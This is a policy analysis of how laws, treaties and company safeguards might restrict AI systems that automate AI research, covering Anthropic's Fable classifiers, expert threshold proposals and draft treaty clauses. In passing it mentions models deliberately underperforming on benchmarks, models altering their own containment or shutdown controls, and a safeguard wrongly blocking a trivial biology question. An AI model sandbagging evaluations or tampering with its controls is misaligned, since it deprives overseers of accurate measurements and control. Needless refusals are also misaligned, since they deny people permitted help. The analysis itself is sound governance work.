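The biology safeguard most obviously needed correction. In June it switched a journalist at Understanding AI to another model for asking "What is protein?" In August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

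By October, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* described the restriction on AI development as covering "a narrow set" of tasks. As of September, frontier development, biology and distillation were among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. When Anthropic blocks a request before Claude produces any output, it charges the customer only if the request falls into one of these three categories, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The policy suggests that Anthropic has some confidence in its classifiers, but the help page gives no error rates.

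| | At launch | After the reversal | By October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Fable answers less effectively, without notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with notice, or the request is refused with a reason | An Opus model answers, with notice, or the request is refused with a reason |
| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training, AI chip design | The same | Distributed training, AI chip design, low-level code for certain non-standard chips |
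| Information about reach or errors | About 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations | Warning of more false alarms | Among the lowest false-positive rates, with no number |

The October list omits pretraining pipelines, but Anthropic may still restrict them, since it introduces each list with "such as" or "for example". The addition of code for non-standard chips fits the national security reason. It also shows that the rule has little to do with the model's ability, because writing fast code takes much the same skills for a common chip as for an unusual one.

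It is unclear whether the restriction applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The help page covered only Fable 5 and 5.1. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says the two versions differ mainly in those two fields.

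They don't mention AI development, but the restriction may well have carried over to 5.2. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also describe only safeguards for dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity, yet the help page confirms that the restriction on AI development applied to that model.

### Telling research from ordinary coding

Anthropic could restrict this work without making Fable much worse at everyday programming. Fable 5 with its safeguards scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a demanding test of software engineering, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, with Fable at 84.3 percent and Mythos at 88. About a fifth of Fable's attempts on that test triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. Other safeguards must have triggered these switches, because the AI development safeguard did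 not yet cause any when Anthropic first published the results.

Training infrastructure is probably one of the easier parts of AI research to recognise. Few customers train models across many chips or design AI processors, and those who do use specialised tools and terms. But a request to find out why a program runs slowly could come from an AI researcher or an online shop. Low error rates on infrastructure requests don't show that a classifier could handle general programming requests like this one.

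A low false-positive rate can also coexist with many wrong blocks. Let $b$ be the share of requests that really concern restricted work, $d$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged requests that it flags correctly is

$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

Suppose that one request in 10,000 concerns restricted work, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags two in every 10,000 harmless ones. It would then flag about 0.03 percent of all requests, the same share that Anthropic forecast, but only 31 percent of the flagged requests would concern restricted work. These inputs are invented, but they show that a safeguard can affect very few requests and still be wrong about most of those it flags. The errors would probably fall on people who do related work, such as safety researchers.

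None of Anthropic's published figures measures $d$, the most important number for a regulator. A low false-positive rate doesn't show good detection, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have no false positives. The people Anthropic most wanted to stop also have the strongest reason to disguise their requests, so even a good detection rate on ordinary traffic might not apply to them.

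### Research outside the restriction

The examples of restricted work are mostly large-scale training code and chip-level code. They don't include designing experiments, interpreting results or choosing the next question, and much work on training data and later-stage training may also be unrestricted. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on AI4AI-Bench, in which agents rewrite training algorithms. Unless the testers had special access, the model could still do a substantial kind of AI research under the restriction.

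Customers whose requests the safeguard blocks also still get help from an Opus model. Suppose restricted tasks take up a share $s$ of a competitor's research time, Fable makes any task $v$ times as fast, and the weaker model makes it $w$ times as fast. With Fable on the permitted tasks and the weaker model on the rest, research overall runs

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1-s}{v}+\frac{s}{w}}$$

times as fast as without AI. If $s$ is 20 percent, $v$ is 2 and $w$ is 1.5, the result is 1.88, compared with 2 for unrestricted use of Fable. The safeguard would slow the competitor by only 6 percent. If the weaker model gave no help at all with the restricted tasks, the result would be 1.67, a loss of 17 percent. The effect could be larger for a company whose main obstacle is infrastructure, such as one trying to train models on unfamiliar chips.

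This precedent would be of little use for a capability ban. An inspector who tested Fable's weights without the classifiers would be testing Mythos, with all its research ability. To the extent that the restriction worked, it was because Anthropic ran the model on its own computers and could check every request. The restriction was never aimed at Anthropic's own researchers, who used Mythos 5 in their work. Restricting them would require a classifier that the company could not switch off or retrain, and someone outside the company to decide which requests counted as frontier development.

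## How drafters and expert panels have tried to define the line

A law or treaty needs wording that companies can follow and inspectors can apply, whereas Anthropic could describe its restriction with a few examples and change it when customers complained. An early attempt was the 2024 Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior AI scientists. It called for a rule that AI systems must have "explicit human approval and assistance" before they copy or improve themselves, but it didn't define improvement or approval. Under that wording, an engineer who accepts a thousand code changes a day without reading them could be said to have approved them all.

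### Doubts about red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and asked them about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. According to their abstract, 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, instead use the chart of individual answers, where 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Neither number is exact, because the researchers answered in conversation and Claude sorted their answers into categories for the charts.

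Despite this worry, the interviewees disagreed about red lines, and even supporters expected practical problems. One problem, raised by the forecaster, was that a threshold tracks the danger less closely as it becomes more concrete. If a law prohibited any model that scores above 40 percent on a certain research benchmark, for example, an inspector could easily check compliance. But a model might pass 40 percent because its developer had trained it on similar problems, or stay below by deliberately underperforming. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would be closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure that.

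A scientist at a frontier company expected that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A former frontier-company scientist said that a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial work, while one drawn too late would be useless when needed. Red lines are crude rules that can't adapt to circumstances, but everyone can see what they require. Another scientist called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

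Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI does inside companies. These opinions may not be typical, since only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to talk. The interviews also took place before the rapid rise in AI-led research that Anthropic reported in 2026.

### Two thresholds from a workshop

Another group, twenty experts from universities, companies, civil society and government, did agree on where to draw lines at a two-day meeting. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents their two thresholds, each with precautions that companies should have ready before they reach it.

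A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". It has crossed the threshold if giving up agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would.

Suppose that agents make research $v$ times as fast, so giving them up would cut output to $1/v$ of its present level. Suppose also that output grows with the number of staff $N$ as $N^b$, so halving the staff would cut output to $1/2^b$. The company has crossed the threshold if

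$$v>2^b$$

If output is proportional to staff, $b$ is 1 and the agents must more than double the pace of research. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, $b$ might be 0.5, and a speed-up of just over 1.4 times would be enough.

If Kwa is right that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, the company has probably crossed this threshold. Yet by Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led only 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026. A company can therefore "automate most" of its research under this definition while people still lead most of the work. A ban on models at Threshold One would probably cover products already on sale.

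Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. Clymer and colleagues attach rough numbers to each part:

- "Rapidly" means, for example, within a year.
- "Catastrophic capabilities" could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little compute" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training.
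- "Little human assistance" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could provide.

This is much closer to the danger that worries supporters of a ban, but an inspector could hardly test for it. A direct test would mean giving the agents a year and a huge budget to see whether they became catastrophically dangerous. Any safer test would require extrapolating from smaller experiments. The compute limit is also high. If a frontier training run cost $1 billion, agents that needed $90 billion worth of computing would still qualify.

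Before the first threshold, Clymer and colleagues want companies to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and to be able to detect agents that misuse compute. Before the second, companies should be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from theft. The paper doesn't propose a ban at either threshold, and calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

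### Why the experts came to different answers

The interviewees considered limits that would set off a major response, whereas the workshop participants were deciding when companies should have their precautions ready. Preparing too early wastes some of a company's money, while a premature government ban stops useful work, so the same person could reasonably accept a vague threshold for preparation and reject it for a ban.

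The format probably also mattered. People at the workshop were working towards a common text, while Field and colleagues spoke to people one at a time, promised them anonymity and looked for dissenters.

The workshop's agreement doesn't refute the forecaster either. Its thresholds track the danger fairly well because they are abstract. Clymer and colleagues suggest indicators to watch, such as how much code agents write and the length of the tasks they can complete, but don't say what values would show that a company had crossed a threshold.

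A more recent attempt starts from how companies use a model. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The paper is the first part of a series on the subject from the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on emerging security threats.

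Configurations matter because the same model can be used in very different ways. It might suggest changes to training code that an engineer checks one by one, or it might run a loop that trains and tests its successor overnight. An inspector who tested only the model would get the same result in both cases. A line between configurations would therefore suit a restriction on use better than a ban on capabilities.

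Bodkin and colleagues would draw the line at human understanding. They point out that companies now publish many measures of automation, but nobody has said what value would be too high. Under their proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence. The staff would have to answer without AI help. Between them, they would need to know the design and code thoroughly and the findings well. They would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which experts in general don't understand well. If they failed, they would pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until they could explain it.

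This would give the "human approval" in the Beijing statement a concrete meaning. It would also keep research from getting far ahead of the people in charge, however capable the models were, so it wouldn't require separating research ability from general ability. But the pace of research would depend on how strict the auditors were, and they could check only a sample of the work.

### Training runs aimed at AI research

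Of the main proposals for a legal limit, MacAskill's depends most on separating AI research ability from general coding and reasoning ability. In his note for Forethought, he proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and are "aiming at producing AI that can meaningfully automate ML research and engineering". The monopoly would also cover AI for chip design and for other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for anything else.

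MacAskill describes two ways to regulate training runs above the threshold. In the first, a company needs permission for every such run, which it gets if it is trusted, accepts oversight and agrees not to try to meaningfully improve automated AI research. In the second, companies don't need permission, but making a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves automated AI research is illegal. MacAskill considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier.

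If the abilities are entangled, the two versions fail in opposite ways. The promise in the first version concerns what a company tries to do, so a company could train a model purely to fix customers' software, keep its promise and still end up with a model that is much better at research engineering. The second version concerns the result, so the same company would have broken the law by making a good programming assistant.

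MacAskill assumes that the abilities are separable when he says that companies could still make large profits from AI that can't do AI research. He also wants governments to encourage narrow superintelligence in helpful fields such as forecasting, policy analysis and ethical deliberation, and compares it to superhuman chess and Go programs. The comparison is weak for forecasting, because a chess program contains no knowledge of neural networks, while MacAskill wants forecasting systems to predict, among other things, which AI capabilities will arrive soon. A system that did this better than any human would probably also be good at predicting which experiments will succeed, which is part of research taste.

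### The comparison with fraud

MacAskill doesn't think the law needs an exact definition. He notes that financial fraud is illegal even though no statute can specify every condition under which it occurs. Training runs above the threshold would be so expensive that only a handful of companies could attempt them. The international project could audit their models regularly during training, or place its own supervisors at each company.

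The comparison answers part of the objection from the note's reader, who thought it would be "rather difficult to draw a bright line" around AI that can do AI research. Many laws rely on general standards, and a supervisor who deals with five companies can settle doubtful cases as they arise. But typical cases of fraud are clear. A fraudster knowingly deceives people for gain, and a baker who sells bread at the marked price clearly does not. Honest businesses can usually avoid the uncertain cases.

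A frontier developer may not be able to. If training a model for customers also improves its research ability, the legality of the company's main product is uncertain. Evidence of intent, which often decides fraud trials, would also help less, because the company could give an innocent commercial reason for nearly everything that made its model better at research. The comparison shows that a law can work with a blurred boundary, but not that this boundary would leave frontier models much room on the legal side.

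Lawmakers could make the line clearer by listing tasks that a model must not be able to do. For instance, a model might be illegal if testers could get it to train a small language model as well as a professional team does. Companies would then know exactly what to avoid, but the list would have the weakness the forecaster described, because a model might fail every task on it and still speed up research in some other way.

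### Limits on compute and research activity

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to halt progress before anyone creates human-level AI that could automate AI research. Its rule on training does not require anyone to measure research ability, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts the arithmetic operations in a training run instead:

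| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than $10^{22}$ | Allowed without approval |

A data-centre chip that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second would take about 79 years to reach the upper limit, and a thousand such chips would take about a month. Some models were already over the limit when the draft appeared in November 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had taken about $4\times10^{24}$ operations. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high could be disastrous.

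The count is only a rough substitute for ability. If training efficiency kept doubling every four and a half months, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 after nine months without exceeding the limit. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

That restriction is difficult to word, as a related draft treaty shows. The treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that MIRI's draft takes as its starting point. *Article VIII* restricts "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" if they would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers training methods for scattered or consumer hardware, forms of AI other than machine learning, and advances in designing and manufacturing AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as either "Controlled", which governments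 must monitor, or "Banned". Countries could not assist banned research, even by teaching or publishing it.

This wording applies to people as well as machines, so an engineer who worked out a better training method by hand would break the same rule as an agent that found one. Drafters can therefore avoid assessing what a model can do, but they have to define which work counts as research. Taken literally, the article would restrict a company that made an existing chatbot cheaper to run. Customers would welcome that improvement, but it could also make research agents cheaper.

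The article leaves such cases to officials, who could move activities between the two classes and revise the definitions as conditions change. Its notes mention a precedent for loosening a strict rule. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled nuclear information, and a 1954 law allowed private companies to receive some of it so a civilian nuclear industry could develop.

In its draft, MIRI in effect accepts that drafters can't rely on separating AI research ability from general coding and reasoning ability. The draft would stop every training run above the limit, whatever its purpose, and let people continue to use existing AI that is considered safe.

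### A limit on the speed of progress

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends slowing AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not intervened. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the central rule as "prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI R&D".

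Under Plan A, countries would pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes to a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. Kokotajlo hopes that these systems would then help work out how to make more powerful AI safe. The plan therefore does not require models to be bad at research, and it would work the same way whether or not research ability can be separated from general ability.

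It forbids progress above a certain rate, which raises the question of what that rate should be. Kokotajlo wants research to bring "progress every year but it's not crazy". The choice of a normal pace would matter a lot, since METR's earlier estimate has time horizons growing threefold a year and its later estimate has them growing eightfold.

Regulators would also have to choose whose measurements to trust, because a company could exceed a speed limit by one measure but not by another. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

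Limits on research inputs are easier to measure. Kokotajlo suggests, as a smaller step, requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and development. This would limit research less as companies grew, because a company that tripled its compute could triple its research compute. Someone would also have to decide whether an AI laboratory that rents a model for its own research counts as an ordinary customer.

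A delay would slow the feedback loop more directly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Lifland (another Plan A author) and others. The proposal would cap the compute used for capabilities research and make a company wait before using a new model for AI research. If a company finished a new generation every six months and had to wait six months, it would always do its research with the previous generation. Customers could use the new model immediately, so the rule would not reduce its general ability. But the company would have to keep the new model out of its research while using it for other programming, and inspectors would have to distinguish the two uses.

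*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's compute is doing, but has no real procedures for making decisions. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader argued for restricting publication of research, because controls on large data centres could fail if someone published an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another participant replied that Plan A already makes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules, but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks.

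A third participant proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting research on algorithms continue, which is almost the reverse of Plan A. This would avoid having to define forbidden research, though better algorithms would gradually make the compute limit less effective.

### Self-improving models and specified activities

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes a summary that Khanna gave CNBC in September. The bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve" until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. It would also ban models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own.

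The phrase could cover very little or nearly the whole industry. Today's models mostly help people build the next model and don't retrain themselves. If the ban applies only to systems that improve themselves without people, it would not have affected Anthropic's research in August 2026, since Claude did none of it fully autonomously. If it applies to any model that contributes to its successor, it would affect every leading developer.

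The definition in the summary is based on what a model does, which avoids the question of whether research ability can be separated from general ability. But the new agency would also license the training of models, before they had done anything. To decide whether a planned model might improve itself, the agency would have to predict the model's research ability. Depending on how the agency made that decision, the bill could become a capability ban in practice.

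IFP wrote a definition of pacing in response to the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. The definition starts with "specifying which automated AI R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks". Its thresholds, and the incentives for companies that exceed them, would apply to those activities.

IFP has not decided whether the activities should be those above a certain speed or those aimed at particular capabilities. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draft guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk and required levels of human oversight. IFP also thinks AI might still improve much faster under pacing than it does today.

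Like Khanna's summary, IFP's definition does not address whether the abilities can be separated. But IFP's criteria for good policy include targeting only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slowing the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and doing little harm if the danger never appears. A broad capability ban that caught general coding models would do badly on all of these. IFP's approach instead depends on distinguishing a company's research from its product work, which should be easier for an auditor who can see the company's projects and budgets than for one who sees only its code.

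| Proposal | What it would limit | Position on separability | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's monopoly | Large training runs aimed at automating AI research | Assumes that the abilities are separable | How much automation is "meaningful" |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training compute and research into better methods | In effect accepts that they are not | Which research to ban |
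| Plan A | Rapid progress driven by automated research | Avoids the question | How fast is too fast |
| Khanna's bill | Models that recursively self-improve | Avoids the question | Whether helping to build a successor counts |
| IFP's pacing | Research activities above a risk threshold | Avoids the question | Which activities, and at what level |

### Definitions for reporting

Lawmakers have come closer to defining AI research ability in the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026. The bill would require companies to report certain models that they use only internally, but it would not ban anything. According to IFP, these models include any that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI.

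"Materially" is no more precise than MacAskill's "meaningfully", but the imprecision matters less here because a company in doubt can file a report. The words "when unprompted" may be a bigger problem. Agents now speed up research mainly when staff prompt them to, so a company might argue that even a very capable model falls outside the definition.

Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strongest reporting and auditing requirements to companies whose systems either lead the field in AI research ability or exceed "some meaningful threshold", which they leave to policymakers. The first condition requires only a ranking of systems, so regulators would not have to say how much research ability is dangerous, and the rule would stay current as models improved. A ban could not use this condition, because banning the leading model would make the next-best model the leader and therefore illegal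 too.

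## What inseparability would mean for ratification and enforcement

A company that is unsure whether a ban's definition covers its model may have to withdraw a product, which a reporting law would not require. How much a country gives up by joining a ban depends on the ban's wording, where it sets the limit, and whether developers can lower a model's research ability without losing general ability.

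### Three clauses and the models they would catch

Imagine a treaty that opens for signature in December 2026. Its drafters are choosing among three clauses:

- **The score clause:** nobody may make or hold a model that scores above 0.15 on AI4AI-Bench, the test in which agents rewrite training algorithms.
- **The purpose clause:** nobody may build a model in order to automate AI research.
- **The freeze clause:** nobody may build a model with a higher rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model on the day of signature.

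Chi and colleagues measured average scores of 0.250 for Claude Opus 5, 0.191 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.174 for Kimi K3, so the score clause would outlaw all three. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 would very probably exceed the limit too. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The score clause covers these models even if entanglement is weak, because it applies to the scores they already have. Entanglement determines what their developers could sell instead. If it is weak, Moonshot could retrain K3 to score 0.14 and offer customers nearly the same product, but if it is strong, getting K3 below 0.15 would make it much worse at programming.

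The purpose clause would cover the automated researcher that OpenAI plans to have by March 2028. It probably wouldn't cover Sol or K3, which companies sell for general work, unless internal records showed that a developer had built them to do research. If entanglement is strong, the clause would achieve little, because OpenAI could cancel its plan, train the next Sol for programmers and still get a model that is good at research. A model trained only for programmers would stay poor at research, as the drafters intended, if entanglement is weak.

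The freeze clause prohibits no existing model, but it bars every developer from building one with a higher general rating than today's best. If research ability depends closely on general ability, the clause will also keep research ability near its present level. If not, a developer could legally build a model with the same general rating as today's best but far more skill at research.

| Clause | Existing models caught | If strongly entangled | If weakly entangled |
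|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Developers can't legally sell an equally good programmer | Developers can sell retrained versions |
| Purpose | Probably none | Commercial training still produces good researchers | Commercial models stay poor at research |
| Freeze | None | Research ability stays near its present level | Developers can still build a specialised researcher |

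### Who would pay

If entanglement is strong, the score clause would be by far the most expensive of the three. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Losing its best models would cut revenue at once but leave the commitments in place, so chip makers, data-centre builders and lenders would share the loss.

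More than a billion people use AI, but customers who rely on agents for long software projects would bear most of the loss, because the models they need are the most likely to exceed a research limit.

The losses would also fall unevenly on countries. The United States would lose the most revenue and China probably the second most, while a country with no frontier developer would lose access to some products but would have no comparable industry to lose. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that several Western leaders see the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives its stock gains and economic growth.

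### Signing a narrow text and refusing its effect

A government could sign the score clause in good faith and later refuse to ratify it. Suppose it values slower AI research at $B$. It expects the clause to cost $c$ if developers can separate the abilities and $C$ if they can't, and it puts the probability that they can't at $q$. It should sign if

$$B>(1-q)\,c+q\,C$$

With $B=8$, $c=1$, $C=20$ and $q=0.3$, the expected cost is 6.7, which is less than the benefit of 8, so signing makes sense. Ratification comes later and, in the United States, requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. By then, companies will have tested their models against the limit and told legislators the results. If the tests show that developers can't separate the abilities, the cost is 20 and the treaty is no longer worth ratifying.

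IFP sees an advantage in concrete thresholds because some people who disagree about slowing AI research differ only in their predictions. Someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a threshold can agree to it while expecting to give up little. But the same people would have the most reason to object once a model reached the threshold, which could happen before the treaty took effect if entanglement is strong.

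### The case for an openly broad halt

Supporters of a broad halt would rather state its drawbacks from the start. MIRI's draft agreement takes this approach, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for an outright prohibition, though only of superintelligence. A legislator can understand "nothing more capable than today's best model" without knowing how AI4AI-Bench works, and would know when voting for the freeze clause that it would stop frontier development.

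A broad halt would also bind competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". Both companies would lose revenue by slowing down, and much more if their rivals did not slow down too.

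Carlsmith explains why two rivals might both keep such an agreement. In his example, a country faces a 50 percent risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to the country, a world it leads is worth 1, a world its rival leads is worth $v$, and a shared outcome is halfway between the last two. If the rival holds back, rushing ahead alone is worth 0.5, while holding back too is worth

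$$0.9\times\frac{1+v}{2}$$

Holding back is better whenever $v$ exceeds about 0.11, so even a country that strongly dislikes its rival could prefer restraint. But if it expects the rival to rush, it has a strong reason to rush too. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave.

Each country must therefore be able to tell whether the other is holding back. Under the score clause, a rival's new coding assistant might be an innocent product or a breach, and the more entangled the abilities are, the harder it is to build such an assistant without breaching the clause. Under the freeze clause, any model above the agreed rating is a breach, whatever its intended purpose.

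The freeze clause doesn't really treat rivals alike, though. Moonshot could keep improving K3 until it matched the best American models, while the leading American companies had to stop improving theirs. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time and leverage to manage the risks, and a freeze would use up that lead. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. His argument for mutual restraint fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will then rush regardless of what the other does.

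### What governments have said

No government statement from autumn 2026 comes close to any of the three clauses. Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, and the President of Finland's office published it. The signatories include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China.

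They ask companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory pre-release testing. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text doesn't define a threshold or mention a pause. Brakel welcomed the proposal for an institution as a first step but thought it was not enough.

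A threshold that triggers a meeting can still be useful when the abilities are strongly entangled. If leaders set it at 0.15 on AI4AI-Bench and then found that every good coding model exceeded it, they would meet too early, but no customer would lose a product. They could use the meeting to decide whether the threshold was meaningful.

Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in the same week that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre wanted every country to exclude from its market any company that failed to meet basic safety requirements. Control over market access gives countries without a frontier developer some power to enforce rules. But if entanglement were strong, using that power to enforce the score clause would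 shut their own businesses out of the best models.

A few days later, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". President Trump prefers "SI" as a name for AI in general, whereas safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A treaty that limited "SI" without defining it could therefore cover anything from customer-service chatbots to systems that don't exist yet.

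The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

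Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle restricts how armed forces use a model, so entanglement doesn't affect it. It also costs AI companies almost nothing, unlike a limit on the models they sell.

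IFP recommends using the US-China talks to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. Either would be useful even if the governments never agreed on a ban. The talks could also include research on whether developers can separate the abilities, so that both countries would know what they would give up under a narrow clause before they signed it.

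### Rules that catch too much or too little

The score clause would be both over-inclusive (catching harmless cases) and under-inclusive (missing dangerous ones). It would ban a copy of K3 that a shop uses only to repair its database. It would permit a model that scored 0.14, even if a company ran a million copies of it with excellent tools and used them to train the model's successor.

Raising the limit would allow more harmless products but also more dangerous research systems, and lowering it would block more of both. If developers can separate the abilities, drafters can look for a limit that allows good commercial models but excludes models that are strong at AI research. If developers can't, no such limit exists, because a good commercial model would also be strong at AI research.

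Details of the test could also decide whether a model is legal. Average scores on AI4AI-Bench roughly double between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, so the treaty would have to specify a setting, which customers could then change. If the limit were 0.17 instead of 0.15, both Sol and K3 would exceed it on the full test, but only Sol would become legal if the disputed puzzle task were removed.

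The purpose clause depends less on such details, but it would not cover a model that became good at AI research through ordinary commercial training. It could also cover a university's attempt to automate a few of its own experiments with a model far weaker than Sol. The freeze clause would stop a better medical model along with a better AI researcher, even if the medical model could do no research.

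### Enforcement against disfavoured companies

If every leading developer is breaking the score clause, officials have to choose whom to pursue first. They could start with the developer of the most dangerous model, or with a company that has criticised the government. Either choice would look lawful, because the company would be in breach.

The US government can act quickly against a single developer. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department ordered it, under export controls, to cut off all foreign nationals from the two models. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the security concerns behind the order as undefined and places the order in a long series of disputes between the company and the government. The order may still have been fair, since a known technique could defeat Fable's safeguards. But under the score clause, officials would not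 need an incident to justify such an order, because Opus 5 would be illegal for as long as Anthropic kept it.

IFP advises policymakers not to create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, and not to put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The purpose clause could cause both problems. Prosecutors would look for evidence that a company meant to automate research. They would find it most easily at companies that publish their goals and measure their progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so a company that wrote nothing down would be at less risk of prosecution.

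Officials would have less discretion under the freeze clause, since no company would be in breach on the day it took effect. They would still have to judge borderline cases. A new model rated one point above the best existing one might be slightly better, or it might have scored well on a few tests by chance. The treaty could allow a margin for error, but every developer would then aim for the top of the margin.

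### Models already downloaded

A clause against holding a model has to deal with existing copies. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, good and easy to customise. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

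Under the score clause, any company with a copy of K3 would hold an illegal model. A government could order thousands of ordinary businesses to delete it, but this would be very expensive, and the government would have little chance of verifying that they had all complied. Or it could exempt existing copies, which would leave a model above the limit in use indefinitely.

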